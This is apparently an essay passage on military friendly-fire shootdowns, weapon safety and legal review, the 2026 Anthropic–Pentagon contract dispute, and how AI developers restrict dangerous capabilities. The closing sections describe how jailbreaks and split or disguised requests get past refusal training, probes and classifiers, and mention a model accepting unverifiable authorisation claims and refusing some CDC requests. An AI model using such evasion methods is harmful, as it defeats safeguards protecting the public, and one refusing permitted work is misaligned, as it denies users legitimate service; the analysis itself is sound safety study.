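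The crew of USS Sides, 18 miles away, watched the same aircraft. Two of them concluded that it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca, and remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Their captain decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and was not transmitting with a military radar. His task was easier because his ship was not manoeuvring in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading straight for it. Still, his crew's judgement is good evidence that people could identify the airliner from the information available that morning.

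### Disputes about the official account

Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the first public account, and most of its important details were wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his account with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles per hour, outside its normal corridor, but it was climbing inside the corridor at no more than 475 miles per hour.

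The ship's position also became part of the dispute. In radio warnings, the crew of the Vincennes said the ship was in international waters. Fogarty recorded, in a single line, that it had entered Iran's territorial waters during the gunfight. According to Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655*, Iran maintains that the United States acted recklessly after repeatedly provoking Iranian forces, and some analysts blamed Rogers for being too aggressive. Crowe argued that Iran was mainly responsible because its gunboats had started the fight and it had let an airliner fly into the area.

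American commanders disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. Crowe doubted they had settled the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked the ship. Crist thought the last report "may have been pivotal". The first such report reached Rogers only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided to fire, when he already believed the aircraft was an F-14. Crowe may therefore be right about the altitude alone, but Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information.

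Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently given what he was told, and that nobody in the Navy had been negligent. Crist had reported an administrative censure in his review, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's covering memorandum.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The US Army's Patriot system uses a ground radar and computers to direct missiles against aircraft and other missiles. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), drawing on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot, traced the automatic mode in *Patriot Wars* to Safeguard, a system built to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely.

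The Tornado was beginning its descent towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The symbol on the crew's screen showed it coming directly at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. With about a minute to decide, they fired, as the rules of engagement allowed in self-defence.

*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, lists several causes. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado met these criteria as it began to descend. If the Patriot crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had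 trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery could query aircraft in the encrypted Mode 4, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry thought the missing codes had made the accident more likely. But if the whole IFF set had lost power, it could not have answered in either mode, which would have been a common-cause failure.

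Communications were another shared weakness on the ground. The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. This limited what they knew about other aircraft nearby, and the inquiry thought it might also have made the Mode 1 codes harder to get.

According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. That explanation is accurate, but it leaves out whether the procedures were good enough, which the British inquiry also considered.

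On 24 March an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it. The Associated Press reported that the strike damaged the radar but caused no American casualties.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. On 2 April, in Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He wanted them to prepare to fire, but in automatic mode the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 instead, and destroyed it.

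Central Command's published summary gave less detail. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the summary stated that two batteries had mistaken White's jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but it explained neither the mistake nor the violation. Ricks's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that the findings took more than 20 months to appear.

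The two accounts differ on whether the false track came from the jet or from interference. Both kinds of error seem to have occurred in the war. Robert Riggs of CBS-11 News (2004), who accompanied a Patriot unit, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on its radars as incoming missiles. In an interview quoted by the AI Incident Database, he also described tracks where there was nothing in the sky. Hawley's account of the F/A-18 is more convincing because it explains how the launch happened.

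### Rare errors and trust in the machine

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties during the 30-day campaign. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, probably stopping them all, and mistakenly shot down two friendly aircraft. That is about one mistaken shootdown per 20,000 sorties, but it is also 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, a large share of the targets a system fires at can be friendly even if it identifies nearly every aircraft correctly.

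Patriot crews had little experience of the system being wrong. Hawley thought a major contributor to the 2003 shootdowns was automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's answer without the checks a person would otherwise make. The Army had come out of the 1991 Gulf War too confident in Patriot, then reduced its crews' experience and training. Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. A general who asked him for help after the shootdowns described a crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

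An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F/A-18 case. Hawley opposed it because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He argued that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if someone is sitting at the controls. The same weakness could affect a person who has to approve an AI agent's actions but almost never sees it make a mistake.

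The crew of Vincennes made nearly the opposite error. Their first false clue, the Mode II code, came from a machine, but after that they believed one another over the computer's correct data. Telling crews to trust computers more might have saved the airliner but would not have saved the Tornado. Hawley recommended training crews on difficult cases until they know when the system is likely to be wrong, which takes longer than teaching them a drill.

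### Whether the systems "worked as designed"

Fogarty wrote that Aegis "functioned as designed", and Crowe agreed. Whether the phrase is fair depends on what it covers:

| | Iran Air 655 | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component failure | None that investigators thought had contributed | The aircraft's IFF | A false missile track, probably from interference |
| Design choice | No altitude on the large screens; an IFF query that did not follow the selected aircraft | Very broad missile criteria; no cockpit warning of some IFF power failures | In automatic mode, a launcher could fire as soon as it was ready |
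| Operator error | A code credited to the wrong aircraft; false altitude reports that nobody checked | Little, given the crew's training and orders | An order to get ready that had the effect of an order to fire |
| Rules and procedures | All unidentified aircraft from Iran counted as "assumed enemy"; captains did not have to wait for an attack | Self-defence rules that did not protect a misclassified friendly aircraft | Standby used as an improvised safeguard |

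The Aegis radar and computers did work, in that they had the right altitude and the right IFF code throughout. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. It is harder to say the same of the displays, which the Navy had designed to help a captain decide. Crowe tried a mock-up, found it hard to separate crucial information from the rest, and recommended more "human engineering" on the displays.

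In the Tornado case, the Patriot computer worked as designed, applying its criteria as programmed, and the fault was in the design of those criteria. "Worked as designed" fits the F/A-18 case least well, because no designer wanted the radar to report a missile that did not exist. The launcher and interceptor then worked as intended, which made the radar's error fatal.

### Mishaps, reliability and safety

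The Department of Defense's later investigation rules count friendly fire as a mishap, so the two Patriot shootdowns would qualify. Iran Air 655 is hard to classify, like any other mistaken strike, because Rogers meant to destroy the aircraft but not to kill civilians.

Even when such deaths count, the risk matrix in MIL-STD-882E is a poor guide to them. Under the standard's example ranges, two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties would be a Remote probability and a Serious risk. But if the shootdowns are counted against the coalition's Patriot units, of which there were about 60, two in a month would be Probable and the risk High. An engineer could not work out from either rating that a screen should show altitude, or that what happens when a launcher becomes ready should change.

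Nancy Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety better explains these incidents. A part is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires. A system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. Safety depends on how the system's parts, its operators and their instructions work together. A dud shell is unreliable but may be safe for the crew that fired it. A missile battery that promptly destroys everything matching a faulty target description is reliable but unsafe, and would be more dangerous if it were faster.

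Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Engineers should ask which actions would be dangerous in which circumstances, and whether the people and machines in charge have the information to avoid them. In the F/A-18 case, the instruction "ready" was safe in semi-automatic mode but dangerous in automatic mode. An analysis that looks for broken parts could easily miss this, because nothing has to break. On Vincennes, the dangerous action was firing on an unidentified aircraft, and the most useful evidence against it was on a small panel that the captain did not normally use.

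Her distinction explains the Tornado case less fully, because a part did fail. The British inquiry concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, so better IFF would have helped. But some transponders were bound to fail across 41,000 sorties, and a safe system also had to cope with friendly aircraft that did not reply.

### What the armed forces changed

After the 1988 shootdown, Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted crews to practise with target drones that flew like airliners, and airlines to cross the Gulf above 25,000 feet. Crist ordered his forces to correct the guidance that treated every unidentified aircraft from Iran as an assumed enemy.

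In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) argued that how the armed forces buy and develop software contributed to both the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns. He found the same problem in the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John McCain and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but its own review criticised designers for adding automation without considering its effect on sailors trained on older equipment. The Navy evidently had not applied the lesson about displays to all its ships.

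Britain began to fix the Tornado's cockpit warning and to require an IFF check with a controller after every take-off. In the United States, the Defense Science Board called for safe corridors for returning aircraft, more control for Patriot operators, and repairs to Mode 4. Its members were puzzled that the military had not already fixed Mode 4, which had performed poorly in many exercises.

The quickest American change was also the most restrictive. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrives. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so the restriction was never tested. People can also die when Patriot fails to fire, as in 1991, when a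 software fault, which Ding also cites, kept a battery from engaging a Scud that hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers.

The Air Force still held that authority in 2017. By then the Army had added more oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it had not lengthened training much. Crews still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

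Mistaken shootdowns have continued. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, of the same class as Vincennes, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. One such case does not establish that the reforms failed, since it does not show how many aircraft crews identified correctly. The Army's own trials are more informative because testers know which targets are friendly. Hawley reported in 2017 that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when crews faced unscripted events they had not practised for.

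## Who judges a weapon's intended effects

A safety engineer can ask whether a ship's screens should show an aircraft's altitude, but not whether the captain should fire. The armed forces divide responsibility for a weapon's harm among three groups. Engineers answer for harm that nobody intended. Lawyers carry out a legal weapons review, which examines whether a new weapon's intended use would comply with the law of war. Commanders answer for each attack. For an aircraft bomb, the division looks like this:

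| Who | Typical question | When | What they leave to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineers | Could the bomb explode on its loading cart? | From design to disposal | Whether anyone should drop it |
| Weapons lawyers | Would its normal use break the law of war? | Before the armed forces buy or field it | Whether a particular target is lawful |
| Commanders and their legal advisers | Is this building a military target, and would the expected harm to civilians be excessive? | Before each attack | Whether designers should have made a different bomb |

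### Legal weapons review

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each member state to determine whether using a new weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so lawyers should start their review while engineers can still change the design.

The lawyers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as treaties do for chemical and biological weapons. If not, they ask whether the weapon would by its nature cause unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. States that have joined the protocol must also consider whether the weapon would cause severe and lasting damage to the natural environment.

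The rules on lasers show how closely this work borders on safety engineering. A 1995 treaty bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not a laser rangefinder that might blind a soldier by accident. Safety engineers try to reduce the risk of that accident, while lawyers deal with weapons built to cause the same injury.

The review covers a weapon's normal or expected use. Governments do not have to foresee every possible misuse, since a soldier can commit a crime with almost any weapon. They also do not have to publish the result, and no international body checks their work. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but only about twenty or thirty are publicly known to have a review procedure.

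The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 is not a treaty obligation for it. The country reviews weapons under its own policy, which dates from 1974, three years before the protocol. Lawyers in the service buying the weapon usually conduct the review. Like the members of the safety boards, they belong to the same armed forces as the weapon's future users.

### Directive 3000.09 and unintended engagements

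This division of labour depends on a person choosing the target after the engineers and lawyers have finished. But once someone has activated an autonomous weapon system, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, so its designers make part of the commander's decision in advance.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, therefore brings safety and legal review together. It replaced a 2012 directive of the same name. It focuses on "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

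This makes a legal limit part of an engineering requirement. Engineers must apply MIL-STD-882E and make unintended engagements acceptably unlikely, so they need to know how much civilian harm would be unlawful. The department's definition of "failure" also includes faulty interaction between people and machines, enemy decoys and unexpected situations. An analysis based on this definition could cover the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 better than a search for broken parts. As with the risk matrix, a designer could satisfy a careless reading of the rule with a weapon that never fires, but the department explicitly rules out that reading.

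Three senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Two of the three are the same each time, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. At the first stage they check, among other things, that:

- the weapon will stop or consult its operator if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area;
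- its design and planned use account for the risk to people and objects that are not targets;
- lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

Before fielding, the officials need evidence from realistic tests, a completed legal review and a plan for monitoring the weapon in service. They also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. If engineers later change its algorithms or targets so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it, the weapon goes through both stages again.

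Several kinds of weapon can skip the senior approvals. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attacks and target equipment, not people. Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles would probably qualify, although a launcher in that mode fired the interceptor that killed an American pilot in 2003. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the approvals when the military need is urgent. The waiver does not cover the legal reviews that the directive requires for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

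The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to autonomous systems that are not weapons. An AI model that only summarises intelligence reports for a targeting staff would probably fall outside it, even if a commander relied on the summary to choose a target.

### The 2023 change to MIL-STD-882E

In August 2022 Lloyd Austin, then the secretary of defense, approved a plan to reduce civilian harm in American military operations. One of its actions was to update MIL-STD-882E by the end of September 2023, so that safety reviews of future weapons would include features that protect civilians. The plan named three examples, which Hales quoted:

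| Feature | What it would do | When it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Render safe | Make a munition harmless when nobody wants it to explode | After it has landed as a dud or someone has abandoned it |
| Pre-planned post-launch abort | Stop or divert a weapon in flight | When a crew discovers a mistake after firing |
| Scalable yield | Let the crew choose a smaller explosion | When civilians are close to a lawful target |

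These features reduce harm from a weapon that works, whereas a fuze's safety features usually protect only the side firing the weapon, until safe separation. But even with an abort feature, the crew of USS Vincennes would have had little time to notice their error and abort, because their first missile hit Flight 655 only 38 seconds after the captain turned the key. An abort command also needs a radio link, which an enemy might jam or imitate.

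The department issued the change on 27 September 2023, three days before the deadline. According to Hales, it made four additions concerning civilian harm:

1. The foreword now includes reducing the risk of civilian harm among the department's commitments, and names civilian-harm planners among the people who should use the standard.
2. The list of acronyms includes the new terms.
3. A new definition describes civilian harm as death or injury of civilians, and damage to civilian objects, that result from military operations during hostilities. Wider effects, such as the loss of services on which civilians depend, count "to the extent practicable".
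4. Civilian-harm requirements appear among the examples of requirements that a programme must identify, put into the weapon's specifications and pass on to its suppliers.

The other edits were mostly housekeeping, though one reworded a general section so that it would bind contractors.

The edits Hales listed leave the definition of mishap unchanged, so it still covers only unintentional harm. The new definition of civilian harm does not require the harm to be unintentional. If a commander attacks a headquarters knowing that a cleaner inside will probably die, the cleaner's death is civilian harm but not a mishap. The matrix therefore does not cover it, and the rules on risk acceptance do not require anyone to sign for it.

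The fourth addition is the most practical, but it depends on someone else having written a requirement. If no one has asked for a missile with a post-launch abort, its engineers have no such requirement to identify. The three features in the action plan do not appear in the wording Hales quoted from the standard. Insensitive munitions, which appear in the same list of examples, have six tests with a pass mark for each, but the 2023 change sets no tests or pass marks for civilian harm.

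### What became of the civilian-harm programme

The Pentagon turned the plan into lasting policy on 21 December 2023, when Austin approved DoD Instruction 3000.17. The Lieber Institute's *New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) explains that the instruction requires the officials in charge of research and of buying weapons to include civilian harm in their system safety policies. The instruction also requires the services and regional commands to identify weapon improvements that would reduce the risk to civilians without making the weapons less effective.

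The instruction also standardised what happens after an attack. Staff first compare a report of civilian harm with records of operations. If they find a possible match, the command may assess whether American forces "more likely than not" caused the harm, and estimate a range for the number of casualties. The assessment does not depend on anyone having broken a rule, and commanders can order a separate investigation into possible misconduct. The instruction allows for staff being unable to assess every incident in a large war.

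In October 2024, DeLuca and Vega described how engineers could help before an attack, with better sensors for identifying targets, models of collateral damage, and databases of places that forces must not strike. They also described a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which would collect lessons and train staff for the whole department.

The programme lost political support soon afterwards. In March 2025 American newspapers reported that the Pentagon, now under Secretary Pete Hegseth, planned to close both the centre and the policy office that oversaw the work. Congress had established the centre by law, so the department could not abolish it on its own, but it could take away its staff and work.

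Even after that decision, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which contains the change, is still the current edition of MIL-STD-882E. Its usefulness depends partly on people outside the safety office, because engineers need requirements written by someone who understands how civilians live near likely targets. Even if the standard doesn't change, closing those offices would leave fewer people to write these requirements.

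### Lawful harm that no one fully owns

Suppose an air force drops 1,000 bombs, and planners expect each to kill one civilian on average. Before each attack, a commander correctly judges that this harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage, so all the attacks are lawful. If a bomb with half the explosive would have destroyed 600 of the targets without killing any civilians, using it on those targets would have saved about 600 people.

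The safety engineers, lawyers and commanders each did their jobs, but none of them had to answer for the total harm from the attacks. The engineers had no mishap to report because the bombs worked and the attacks went to plan. The lawyers were right to approve the bomb because crews can aim it and no treaty bans it. The law requires commanders to take feasible precautions when they choose a weapon, but they can choose only from the weapons available.

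The same air force would require a senior official to accept a much smaller danger to its own loaders, even a 1 in 100,000 lifetime chance of the bomb exploding during loading. It would not require anyone to make an equivalent decision about the 600 civilians.

The U.S. Air Force uses the category "incident" for planned or unplanned occurrences that cause injury or damage but do not meet its criteria for reporting a mishap. As worded, this could include a lawful air strike, but its drafters almost certainly did not have air strikes in mind. Directive 3000.09's definition of an unintended engagement does not cover foreseeable deaths within the permitted limits either, because it includes collateral damage only when it exceeds those limits.

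Safety engineers cannot take on this responsibility alone, because they have no authority to decide how a country fights. The 2023 change suggested a more modest arrangement, in which military planners specify how a weapon should spare civilians and engineers make sure it does. That could have worked for the smaller bomb, but only if a planner had asked for it before the war.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

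The company that makes the weapon takes part in the three groups only by supplying engineering work. In 2026 a dispute over Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model, tested whether a supplier may also limit what the military does with its product. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

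Anthropic's terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) to require "any lawful use" in its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions. In late February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

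The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out Anthropic's reasons. The company thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. This resembles a safety engineer's judgement about unintended engagements. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly because Claude might collect more about Americans than its users intended, and partly because AI made possible surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The second argument applies even to surveillance that works exactly as planned, which the traditional division leaves to lawyers and officials.

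The Pentagon argues first that the government, not a contractor, decides how to fight. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Officials also worried that the software might stop working at a critical moment. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they cited the company's ability to change the model and its safeguards, and an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argued that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that if it reserves control over lawful military uses, the military cannot be sure an essential system will work.

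Anthropic replied that its restrictions were only contractual. It could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. In the one case in the record where a model's safeguards blocked government work, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial version, not the one for national security customers, and the court found no sign that anyone had introduced the limits maliciously. The incident supports the Pentagon's general worry about refusals more than its suspicion of sabotage.

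Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and two courts reached opposite results:

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | For Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
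| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No; it did not meet the statute's definition | Yes; the law covers manipulation of a product even with good motives |
| Did the government punish its speech? | Yes, unlawfully | No; the reason was its refusal of a contract term |
| Did it get a fair procedure? | No | Yes; any error in the notice did no harm |

The courts also stressed different facts about the technology. In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running in a national security system, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In Washington, the majority held that the company still shaped Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department could not use systems "trapped in amber". Both points can be true. An air force can keep the same bomb for decades, but a customer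 that wants up-to-date AI depends on its supplier's future choices.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court's majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read the 2018 law as covering subversive and deceptive acts, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

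Neither court decided whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 leaves that question to the department's own testers and senior officials, but the department can change the directive. If a later secretary withdrew the directive's safeguards, a contract permitting any lawful use would not by itself preserve them, whereas a supplier's restriction would remain until the supplier agreed to lift it. This is a real advantage of Anthropic's approach for anyone who distrusts the department's future policies. The Pentagon's objection is equally real, because the restriction would also bind a secretary whose plans were lawful and well tested, and voters cannot remove a company's management.

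Judge Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, so the government could always have declined to buy Claude. The appeals court's ruling also lets it keep Claude out of its contractors' work on its systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

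## Restricting dangerous capabilities in AI models, compared with weapon safeguards

Anthropic offers one AI model under two names, with safeguards that depend on what it knows about the customer. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Claude Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards in those fields. OpenAI similarly planned to release its Astra model broadly but give only a limited group of testers access to its full power, according to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026).

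Both companies are restricting an ability that customers want. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to run an attacker's code, in 245 of 250 attempts. Security teams use such exploits to show that a flaw needs urgent repair.

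### The controls in use in 2026

Developers first decide how dangerous a model is, because that determines how much protection it needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* places Astra at the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which no earlier OpenAI model had reached. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Anthropic's own scale for biology and chemistry has two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, and the upper one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached only the lower threshold, but held that view "with some uncertainty".

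These thresholds are much vaguer than the numerical limits on nuclear weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the newest Mythos falls short of the upper biology threshold, but wanted to know what test result would have put it over that threshold. Developers can also change their thresholds. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra neared the critical level.

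Once a model is on sale, a request to it passes through several controls. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. On Fable 5.1, a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, also screens all traffic for anything related to cyberattacks. The probe passes what it flags to a classifier, a separate AI model that helps decide whether to block the conversation. If the conversation is blocked, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most of Anthropic's services.

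| Control on an AI model | What it does | Nearest weapon safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of legitimate use | Unlocks an ability when the circumstances suggest a proper purpose | The launch environments a fuze senses |
| Refusal training | Makes the model itself decline harmful requests | Fuze software, which reviewers assume will fail |
| Probes and classifiers | Examine requests and answers from outside the model, and block some | The barrier in a fuze |
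| Vetted access | Gives a less restricted version to customers whom staff have checked | Coded locks |
| Approval for access to weights | Requires several people to agree before anyone can reach the model's files | The two-person rule |
| Filtered training data and unlearning | Keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, or remove it | Less sensitive explosives |
| Delayed or limited release | Restricts a new model to a few users at first | Certification before a munition enters service |

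### Evidence of legitimate use

A fuze can rely on acceleration and spin because it senses them directly and accidents rarely produce both. An AI model cannot directly check a user's stated purpose, and an intruder can type "I am testing my own company's server" as easily as someone for whom it is true. In a fuze engineer's terms, the statement is an event, like the unplugging of a missile's cable, because it normally accompanies proper use but can happen without it.

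Models sometimes accept such statements. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. Reviewers also found Mythos 5.1 slightly more likely than its predecessor to speak as an extremist when a user presented the request as academic or historical.

In current AI practice, the closest equivalent to a launch environment is source code, the readable text from which programmers build software. Anthropic lets every user of Fable 5.1 search source code for flaws but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software. People who maintain a program normally have its source code, while attackers often do not. The model can examine the code directly but would have to trust a user's claim about their job.

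This evidence is still weak for software whose source code is public, since an attacker can download it. The rule also blocks some honest people who have only the compiled program. A developer could ask for more evidence, for example by requiring a customer to place a specified file on the server they want to test, which an outsider who has not yet broken in could not do. Combined with an identity check, this would give two different kinds of evidence, but one stolen administrator's account might supply both, which would be a common-cause failure.

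Biology has no such simple test. A model can't observe the laboratory where someone will use its advice, so it must rely on documents and other people's reports, much as a badly designed fuze relies on a guidance computer's report of acceleration.

Fuze design suggests that AI developers should require two kinds of evidence before granting access to a dangerous capability, chosen so that no single theft or lie could supply both, and should check each directly where possible. Developers cannot be as confident in this safeguard as fuze designers are, because people will study the requirements and try to meet them, whereas nobody spins a shell just to arm its fuze. An approved customer may also use a model for months and change their purpose during that time, while a shell does one thing shortly after it arms.

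### A safety argument that gives refusal training no credit

The US Army's fuze board tells analysts to assume that software will fail, and then asks what else would prevent an explosion. The same assumption is reasonable for refusal training. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without its production safeguards on a fixed set of harmful requests in seven languages. The model responded harmlessly 94.67 per cent of the time, so about 1 response in 19 failed. With the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model on its own website, about 1 in 200 failed. The grading was deliberately strict, and many of the failed responses discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. Even so, an attacker can rephrase a refused request many times, which raises the chance of eventually getting a harmful response above these average rates.

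If refusal training is not counted as a safeguard, the argument for releasing Fable 5.1 depends mainly on the probe and the classifier. The classifier checks only the conversations the probe passes on, so a harmful one gets through if either the probe misses it or the classifier clears it. This makes the arrangement an OR gate, unlike the two independent locks in a fuze, which must both fail before the fuze can arm.

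If each stage independently missed 1 per cent of harmful conversations, the two together would miss 0.01 + 0.01 − (0.01 × 0.01), or about 2 per cent. If each stage instead examined all traffic and could block it alone, they would miss only 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Anthropic's arrangement saves computation and should block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic can also set the probe to flag almost anything related to cyberattacks, which makes a miss at that stage less likely.

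All these controls are vulnerable to disguised requests. If an attacker splits a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, the model may not refuse them, and the probe and classifier may not flag them. Another classifier trained on similar examples would likely share this weakness, so adding it would help less than its individual test score suggests.

Anthropic measures dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, so in that respect its argument does not rely on refusal training. It does rely heavily on the classifiers. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no more help with cyberattacks than the weaker Opus 4.8, because the classifiers consistently triggered a switch to Opus 4.8 in its tests. Opus 4.8 wrote a working exploit in only 8.8 per cent of attempts on the Firefox test, so the switch makes a large difference when it happens. But these tests measured ability, and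 nobody was trying to hide the purpose of the requests, so the conclusion is less secure for a determined attacker.

The Army's rule, applied strictly, would give a classifier no credit either, because it is software. That seems too harsh when developers can measure how a classifier performs under attack, although the measurement becomes less reliable as attackers learn. AI developers lack the mechanical barrier that allows fuze analysts to ignore complicated code, so they have to argue directly that the software performs well enough.

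### How well classifiers withstand attack

Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful tasks, so an attacker who finds one does not have to find a new jailbreak for each task.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma and colleagues, reports the best-known test of 2025. Red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early version of the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. A more practical version cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7 per cent. But in a public challenge in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

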